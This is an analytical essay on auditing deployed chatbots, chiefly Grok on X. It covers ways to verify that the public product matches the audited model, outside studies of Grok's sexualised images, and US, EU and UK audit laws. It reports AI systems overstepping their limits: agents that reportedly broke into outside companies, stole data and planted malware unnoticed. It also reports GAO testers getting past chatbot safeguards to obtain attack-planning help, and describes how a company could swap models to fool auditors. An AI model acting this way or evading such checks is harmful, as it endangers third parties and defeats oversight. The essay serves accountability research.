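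A chatbot company could do something similar with less effort by applying stricter filters to an auditor's account or API key, without changing the model. Auditing through ordinary accounts is the equivalent of the road test.

Versions can also diverge by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. An auditor testing Claude during that period might have received either normal or degraded answers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between models, so ChatGPT's answers since then have not always come from a single model.

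### Comparing the answers

The simplest check needs no help from the company beyond one trusted sample of the audited version's answers. During the audit, the auditor collects this sample by asking that version a fixed set of questions many times. Later, the auditor asks the public product the same questions and measures how much the answers differ.

A chatbot's wording varies, so two sets of answers from the same version will usually differ somewhat. To estimate how much, the auditor pools the answers from the audited and public versions, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between the groups. The auditor repeats the split and measurement thousands of times. If the difference between the two versions is larger than 95% of the differences between random groups, the versions are probably not the same.

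*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to check 31 commercial API services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. With about ten answers per question, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. A difference could come from an ordinary change, such as compressing the model to save money, and the test does not show whether the difference makes the model less safe.

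A company can make a model swap harder to detect by switching models only some of the time. Suppose the audited model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a cheaper one refuses 75%. If the company replaces the model completely, an auditor needs about 46 answers from each version for an 80% chance of noticing. If it sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the overall refusal rate falls to 93%, and the auditor needs about 2,200 answers from each version. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text outputs have difficulty detecting both partial substitution and compressed copies of the same model.

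Auditors can detect changes to a model much more easily when they can see more than its answers. Some APIs also return the model's numerical score for each possible next word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) used these scores to detect changes as small as a single step of extra training, at far lower cost than comparing whole answers. But consumer chatbots don't show the scores, so an auditor would need the company to provide them for the public product.

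Even a clear difference can have an innocent cause in a consumer product. The chatbot may be using earlier conversations or the user's location, or it may be part of an experiment on a small group of users. The auditor can reduce these effects with new accounts, but only the company can say which one caused the difference.

### Fingerprinting the weights

For a stricter test, the auditor can run the file containing the model's weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight produces a different string. The auditor can publish the string without revealing anything useful about the model. Months later, the company can run the same function on the model it is using and show that the strings match.

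A matching fingerprint proves only that the company still has the audited file. The company could fingerprint one model and answer users with another. The auditor therefore needs to show that particular answers came from the fingerprinted model.

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from the audited model, while keeping the model's weights secret. The company commits to the audited weights, then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) showed in *zkLLM* that this is possible for a model with 13 billion weights, and that one proof took up to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving a million answers one after another would take more than 28 years.

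Random checks would be more practical. The company would first record a commitment for every answer, and the auditor would then verify 100 answers chosen at random. If another model had produced 10% of the answers, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 38,000. If it had produced only 1%, the chance would be 37%, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

A less demanding method suits an auditor who can run the model, perhaps on the company's premises. As the model writes, the company stores a compact summary of its internal activity. The auditor later reruns the same conversation on the audited weights and checks whether the activity matches. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TOPLOC*. The method detected every change they made to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, and needed only 258 bytes per 32 tokens of text. They used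 openly available models, and the method still depends on the company recording the answers users actually received.

### Asking the hardware

Hardware attestation uses evidence from the computer that runs the model. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip fingerprints the software the server loads and signs the result with a secret key the manufacturer installed. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the fingerprint with that of the audited version. If the software also fingerprints the weights as it loads them, one signed statement can cover both the software and the weights.

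Apple handles some of its devices' AI requests on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. It publishes fingerprints of the server software, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they run software matching a published fingerprint. An AI company could offer a similar check, so that the Grok app, for instance, would not connect to a server running an unaudited model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the safety tests themselves inside protected hardware, so that readers could confirm which model produced the results.

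Attestation can be defeated by someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel chips use for attestation, which let an attacker forge the proof, and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protections for AI chips.

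Attestation is less reliable for auditing than for most other uses, because the company under audit usually controls the servers. Google also designs many of its own AI chips, so it would be verifying its own systems unless someone else held the cryptographic keys. Surprise inspections of the machines would help, but they would add to the cost. Attestation is already useful against careless changes and unauthorised edits by staff, but it is less convincing against a company determined to cheat.

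### Filters, ranking and spread

All of these methods work best on the model, but several of Grok's worst failures began in other parts of the system. An employee changed the system prompt before the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, and a code update preceded the Hitler posts in July. The model's fingerprint could have stayed the same during both incidents.

| What the company changes | Comparing answers | Fingerprint of the weights | Hardware attestation |
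|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Often detects it | Detects it if tied to real answers | Detects it if the check covers the weights |
| The system prompt | Detects it if the answers change | Misses it | Detects it if the check covers the prompt |
| A safety filter | Detects it if the questions trigger the filter | Misses it | Detects it if the check covers the filter |
| How the platform ranks posts | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the ranking system is covered too |
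| How many people see a reply | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The gap left by filters is the easiest of these to close because filters are software, so a company can fingerprint them and the system prompt along with the model. It would have to do this for every filter between the user and the answer, including those on separate servers. An image filter might depend on a list of banned words that staff edit several times a day, so its fingerprint would keep changing.

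Ranking is harder to verify. X could prove that it runs the recommendation code it has published, but the results also depend on models trained on users' behaviour and on what people have recently posted. The same code might show a harmful Grok reply to a dozen people on Monday and, after a celebrity shares it, to millions on Tuesday.

An auditor could get around part of this by working backwards from real replies. For each @grok post, X would record the model, system prompt and filters that produced it, how many people saw it, and how many of them reached it through the recommendation system. The auditor would pick public posts at random and ask for their records. A missing record, or one that listed an unaudited version, would itself be a finding.

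## What outsiders can find without the company's consent

Anyone who can collect @grok's public posts can sample them at random without X's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, did this in January 2026 to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had published. Testers can't sample private conversations this way, so they have to pose as users, which tells them less about how often a failure happens.

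### Counting Grok's images on X

The CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 230 on X, which implies a total of about three million sexualised images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 on X.

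The larger estimate has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The estimate for children depends on far fewer cases, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more. If software wrongly flagged one image in 400 as showing a sexualised child, it would produce 50 false cases in a sample of 20,000, about half the number the CCDH reported, so a person would need to check each flagged image.

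The total also depends on what counts as a sexualised image. Conger and colleagues report that the CCDH counted any image showing someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include an image made by a woman who asked Grok to show her in a bikini. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent is lower, though we don't know by how much.

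Others made their own counts at about the same time. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics looked for people in minimal clothing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes how the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the @grok account for 24 hours.

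| Who counted | When Grok posted the images | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

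These results agree fairly well. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing presented as women, so about 43% of its images showed women dressed that way, close to the 41% in the Times count. The Times total of 1.8 million images in nine days works out at about 8,300 an hour, not far from Oh's figure. A large counting error is unlikely when separate teams get such similar results, although AI classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

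### Posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. Its testers used free and paid accounts, tried text, voice, images and video, and switched Grok's Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they set up some accounts with a teenager's real age and others with a false one.

Grok's website didn't check ages, and the app accepted whatever age the user entered. With Kids Mode on, Grok still used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. Its companion character Good Rudi was meant to be suitable for teenagers, but in long conversations it began replying in the voices of the adult companions and gave testers access to explicit content.

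A single account is enough to show that a website doesn't ask for its users' ages, because the sign-up page is the same for everyone. With Good Rudi, the testers could show that the behaviour happened, but not how many teenagers had experienced it. They found it only because they kept talking to it, so a short test before launch could easily have missed it.

Common Sense Media avoided sophisticated ways of getting past the safeguards, since most teenagers wouldn't know them. Its findings are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary teenager might encounter than the results of an expert attack on Grok would be. They apply to Grok as it was in mid-January, and the company may have fixed some of the faults since.

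### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. The information wasn't new, but assembling it could otherwise take weeks or months. GAO confirmed that the plans were viable, partly by interviewing experts.

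The safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them. Since the companies didn't know who was asking, they couldn't apply stricter filters to the government's accounts.

One success per chatbot shows that a determined person can get this kind of help, but not how many people try or how often the companies stop them. GAO's table of results labels the chatbots platforms A to D, so readers can't use it to compare Grok with Gemini. The tests were also out of date by the time the public heard about them, because SpaceXAI had released two new flagship versions of Grok since the spring.

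### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful reply. If testers try *n* conversations at random, their chance of seeing no harmful reply is 0.9999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 30,000.

| Random conversations | Chance of seeing at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

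At five minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Software could run them faster if the platform's terms allowed it. The testers would also learn very little about the rate of harmful replies from seeing just one. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would need roughly 100 harmful replies, which would take about a million conversations.

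A failure this rare can still affect many people. If each of Grok's 117 million monthly users had one conversation a month, about 11,700 of them would get a harmful reply. SpaceX could search its logs for those replies. It would still have to decide what counts as harmful and check the results, but it wouldn't have to rely on chance to reproduce the failure.

Testers can improve their odds by choosing conversations that are likely to go wrong. Suppose one user in 1,000 describes a delusion, and the chatbot encourages it one time in ten. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but testers who pose as deluded users need only 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. To judge the scale of the problem, they would also need to know how many such users there are, which these tests can't show.

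Targeted tests also depend on someone suspecting the fault. Hardly anyone would have thought to test whether Grok would bring up "white genocide" when asked about baseball.

### Public posts and private chats

The CCDH could study images that real users had obtained, so it didn't have to invent requests. It also had an estimate of how many images Grok had posted, so it could use the share in its sample to estimate a total. Requests to @grok are often public too. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the full report on the AI Forensics study, describes collecting 50,000 mentions of the account as well as the images. With both, researchers can study what people ask for and how Grok responds.

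Outsiders have no list of private chats to sample from. Researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, since someone who used Grok to undress a neighbour in a photo is unlikely to volunteer.

Counting only public posts can make a partial fix look complete. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images from @grok fell sharply after X restricted the account in January. But users could still make such images privately in the Grok app and on its website, so some may have moved there instead of stopping. An outsider who counted only public images could not tell the difference.

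The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Grok's failures on X are unusually easy to count, so a company that kept every reply private could look safer even if its model were no safer.

### How an owner can obstruct outside research

A platform owner can suspend testers' accounts, forbid scraping (the automated copying of web pages) in its terms of use, limit how many posts an account can load, or sue. All of these also have legitimate uses. A company should suspend someone who seems to be planning an attack, even if that person turns out to work for the government. Limits on scraping can protect users from companies that want to harvest their posts.

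X sued the CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech. It alleged that the researchers broke its terms by improperly collecting public posts, and that their reports cost it millions of dollars when advertisers left, according to SHOOTonline. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported the CCDH, had argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism.

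X appealed. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. According to EFF, they objected to X's use of state contract law and a federal anti-hacking law against its critics, and argued that modern journalism and research depend on scraping. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

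Neither doubt establishes a right to scrape, so researchers might face other claims even if the CCDH wins. By January 2026, the case had lasted more than two years and the appeal was still pending. The CCDH still counted Grok's images, but a graduate student without lawyers might have avoided the subject.

### What the DSA gives researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. One is to apply to the platform itself for public data. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. They can work for a nonprofit and don't need a university post.

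Researchers from a recognised research organisation can apply for data that isn't public to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for X and Meta. The regulator vets the researchers and can then require the platform to provide the data. A platform may ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't hold the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

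Vetted researchers might be able to find out how often real users receive harmful replies, which outside testers can't. For Grok, this depends partly on whether the chatbot counts as part of X's service or a related system, which the Commission has not yet decided.

In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, applied to X for public data to build a system that detects posts and accounts promoting "nudify" apps. X refused, saying the application had not shown a connection to systemic risks in the EU. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X rejected many other applications in exactly the same words and never answered AlgorithmWatch's complaint. X's stated reason is hard to accept, because the systemic risks listed in the DSA include gender-based violence.

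AlgorithmWatch sought data from other companies for the same project. Apple and Google gave it fairly easy access to their app-store data. Meta offered a tool with burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report offending content. Marsh is describing his own organisation's dispute, but the comparison suggests X was unusually obstructive.

X turned down the request at about the time its users first pointed out that Grok was undressing women. AlgorithmWatch was looking for other companies' tools, so it might not have noticed the problem with Grok. Still, if X had agreed, researchers who specialise in this kind of abuse would have been studying its data months before the scandal.

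### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, lists the Commission's three reasons: X's blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising database was inadequate, and it had failed to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued the CCDH in the United States for breaking its terms on collecting data, but in Europe its restrictions on scraping contributed to a fine.

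In February 2026, X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Musk challenged the decision in three separate cases at the EU's General Court, according to *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026). In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X blames the fine on an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and "grave procedural errors". It also accuses the Commission of misreading the DSA, violating X's right to defend itself and showing signs of bias.

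The court will have to judge the procedural complaints on the evidence. ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports X, makes a broader objection in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), calling the DSA a censorship law. That is a weak objection to this fine, since X could give researchers public data and repair its advertising database without removing any posts.

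If the court won't annul the whole decision, X.AI Holdings wants it to annul the part addressed to the company, or else to cancel or reduce its fines, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). If the court removed only the parent from the decision, the Commission might find it harder to hold an integrated company responsible as a whole.

The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge. It argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That description fits X.AI Holdings, which is based in Nevada, better than X, which serves Europeans through a separate company set up for that purpose. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it had a "solid case" and plenty of evidence.

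X still has to carry out the plan on transparency and researchers' access that the Commission accepted in July 2026. It has six months, until mid-January 2027, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). By then, more than three years will have passed since the Commission opened its investigation. AlgorithmWatch could test the new arrangements by resubmitting its old request. But if X wins in court, it may argue that it no longer has to keep those arrangements.

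### The secrecy of X's risk report

The Commission has also kept evidence from outsiders. In September 2023 a journalist asked it for X's first risk assessment under the DSA. The Commission refused without assessing whether it could release this particular report, arguing that it could presume disclosure would harm X's commercial interests. Once it had opened its investigation of X, it argued that it could presume harm to the investigation too. It later added that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work.

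X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed and 14 months after the journalist's request. The journalist complained that key parts were missing.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission's blanket refusal to release the risk assessment was maladministration. The Commission had compared the assessment to its files on matters such as company mergers, which outsiders have no right to see. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* counters that the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments whether or not they are under investigation. She recommended that the Commission examine the actual document and release as much of it as possible, though her recommendations aren't binding.

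The Commission's concern about trade secrets justified redacting particular passages, which the DSA lets platforms do, but the Commission had withheld the whole document. The delay matters because X had added Grok by the time the public could read the report. Outsiders also need these reports to notice omissions, which is how they learned that X's later assessments left out Grok.

### Protecting good-faith testers

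In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To tell researchers from attackers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for the researchers, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

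A request for help with an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, so the company may suspend a researcher's account. If researchers register their accounts with the company beforehand, the company also learns which accounts to treat carefully. An outside body could keep the list private and identify an account only after the company had suspended it. The researcher would lose a few days, but the company couldn't have prepared special answers.

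Researchers can still be prosecuted, whatever a company promises them. This matters most for image generators, because testing them may break the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce child abuse material. Lawmakers could also make contract terms unenforceable when a company uses them to block research in the public interest, which would have weakened X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

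Legal protection for researchers should come with duties to the people in their data. Researchers who collect 20,000 images to count how many are sexualised will hold pictures that many of the people shown want deleted. They should have to store the images securely, avoid republishing them, and destroy them once others have had a chance to check the count.

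## Which audits the law requires

Legal protection for researchers doesn't give them access to a company's records. A law can require the company to show those records to an auditor, but most AI safety laws don't. When the developer also owns the platform, how useful a required audit is depends on who chooses the auditor, which risks the audit covers, and whether it examines the chatbot deployed on the platform or only the model.

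Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires a yearly outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this goes well beyond what California and New York require. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits nationally, but it has not passed.

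| Measure | Outside audit | Who chooses the auditor | Risks covered | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | The developer | Catastrophic | The model and the developer's procedures |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | – | Catastrophic | The model and the developer's procedures |
| California's SB 53 | None | – | Catastrophic | The model and the developer's procedures |
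| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | The developer, from licensed firms for the continuing assessment | Catastrophic | The model and the developer's procedures |
| US early-access framework | None | – | Up to the government | Unreleased models |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | The developer, though the EU can also appoint experts | Systemic | Mainly the model |
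| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly | The platform | Systemic, plus the Act's other duties | The platform, and any chatbot that counts as part of it |
| UK Online Safety Act | When the regulator orders a report | The regulator, or the company with its approval | Illegal content and harm to children | The platform, including chatbot posts on it |

### What counts as catastrophic

The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Smaller harms from separate incidents are not added together to meet the threshold, however many people they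 affect.

California and New York use the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the FRONTIER Act's definition is nearly identical to the Illinois one. SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. When a large developer releases a model, it must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by saying that none were.

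New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to require better reports, but it is unclear whether it could also require audits, which the legislature left out of the law.

### How the Illinois audit works

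SB 315 requires audits of developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million and whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. SpaceX's rocket revenue would therefore count towards the revenue threshold for Grok's developer.

The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still replace a critical auditor the next year, as X was able to do under the DSA.

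The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the Act that governs safety frameworks. That part requires the company to follow its own framework and report on new models, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. But the Act lets the company set its own risk thresholds.

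The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor comparing hundreds of test results from memory would miss things. The Act mentions only materials, whereas the FRONTIER Act's equivalent clause also lists personnel and systems, so an Illinois auditor who wanted to interview engineers might have to argue for it.

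The company has 30 days to publish the redacted report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the same redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law might not see everything the auditor found. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the audit duty covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

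### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal bill includes a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. For the largest developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI, it adds an assessment of whether the framework itself is good enough. This addresses the case of a company that faithfully follows weak rules.

A new official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations." Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to the developer's records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. Officials could obtain the unredacted report and review any redaction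 in the public version that seemed too broad.

The developer would still choose its verifier, so the bill discourages leniency mainly through the verifier's licence. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. A verifier that stayed quiet about a weakness to keep one client would therefore risk losing all of them. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, as in the Gujarat trial.

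The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a small market, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk little more than its licence.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, could use another process to restrict a model on the same grounds.

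LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Early access for the US government

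A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies can legally decline to take part. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it gives the public no right to a report.

Declining an examination may still be risky. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. An examination that a company is afraid to refuse is somewhat like a compulsory one. But without published standards, outsiders cannot tell what the officials tested.

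The government also has rules for AI that it buys. Branch describes federal guidance that requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them continuously, and stop using any whose risks the agencies can't reduce. These rules could keep a faulty version of Grok out of government offices, but they don't apply to Grok on X.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but the code of practice, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to using them. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

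Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff. A company can forgo outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to take legal action against good-faith testing, which is close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for.

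OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed matters most for audits because it contains the provisions on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models pose others. Its examples of other risks include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent, so the code covers more risks than the American laws. But a company can avoid an outside evaluation by deciding that such images aren't a systemic risk of its model.

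Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can obtain access to the model through an API or to the source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

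Under the Act, when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the AI Office can supervise the system too. It could therefore examine the chatbot people use, but only to enforce the Act's duties for such systems, which are fairly light for an ordinary chatbot. The EU's move to regulate tools that undress people in images could give regulators more to enforce, but a prohibition doesn't by itself require an audit.

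### Britain's "skilled person" reports

Ofcom, the British media regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act lets Ofcom order a report on a platform from a "skilled person", meaning someone with the expertise to examine the matter. Ofcom can appoint this person itself, or make the company hire someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company has to pay for the report and cooperate.

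Ofcom controls who examines the company and what the report covers, which removes the main weakness of the DSA audits. It can order a report when it suspects a breach or wants to assess the risk of one. However, a report happens only if Ofcom decides to use this power, and Ofcom need not publish what it learns.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 over the images Grok was making. The investigation was to examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, had taken proper steps to stop people in Britain from seeing such images, and had removed them quickly. It was also to cover X's protections for children, including age checks for pornography. Ofcom may commission a skilled person's report during an investigation, but doesn't have to. It can fine a company that breaks the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its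 worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The investigation concerned X, where people share what Grok makes. Ofcom explained that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites, or produces pornography. The standalone Grok service therefore fell partly outside the rules that applied to the @grok account. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap.

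### A chatbot that undresses people in photographs

Suppose a company adds image editing to the chatbot on its own social network, and users begin turning photographs of real people into sexual images. This poses no risk of mass injury. The table assumes every measure is already in force.

| Measure | Audit before release? | Audit after release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315, the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | Never for this risk | Never for this risk |
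| US early-access framework | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only if the company treats such images as a systemic risk | Possible if the AI Office investigates |
| Digital Services Act | No, the company assesses the risk itself | Yes, if the chatbot counts as part of the platform or a related system |
| Online Safety Act | Only if Ofcom orders a report in time | Only if Ofcom orders a report |

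Under SB 315, an auditor could have visited the company that same year, while the images were spreading, and correctly reported that it had complied with the law. The audit would have covered the company's precautions against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not the images.

The computing thresholds could exclude the image tool even if the definition of catastrophe didn't. Companies often use a separate model to generate images, and it usually takes far less computing power to train than a leading language model. An image generator might fall below both the American threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

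The DSA audit would come late, since the next round of audit reports was not due until about eleven months after xAI built image editing into X. Having an outsider review the platform's own pre-launch assessment would be a modest extension of the existing duty, and it would involve an auditor before the feature is released. It would also delay launches, so it would make sense only for features with serious potential for harm.

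Ofcom could act before a new feature launches if it knew about the feature in advance, but a regulator often hears about one at the same time as everyone else.

### The American debate over compulsory audits

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Andrew Freedman and the AI governance professor Gillian Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of last summer's hacking incidents only because the AI companies chose to disclose them. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman runs Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the FRONTIER Act.

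These incidents are good evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, but weaker evidence for a yearly audit, since an auditor checking a safety framework might never have opened the relevant logs. A wider duty to report incidents might help more. In Illinois, a developer must report that it lost control of a model only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same condition from New York's law. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-ins it found under that condition, which the FRONTIER Act drops. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins at first, so there is still a role for outsiders who review the records.

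Freedman and Hadfield also expect compulsory verification to create a profession of verifiers independent of the developers, and to give insurers a trusted assessment to use in setting prices. One objection is that there are too few auditors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by delaying the adequacy assessments until a year after the government has licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client, but it does not delay the compliance audits in this way.

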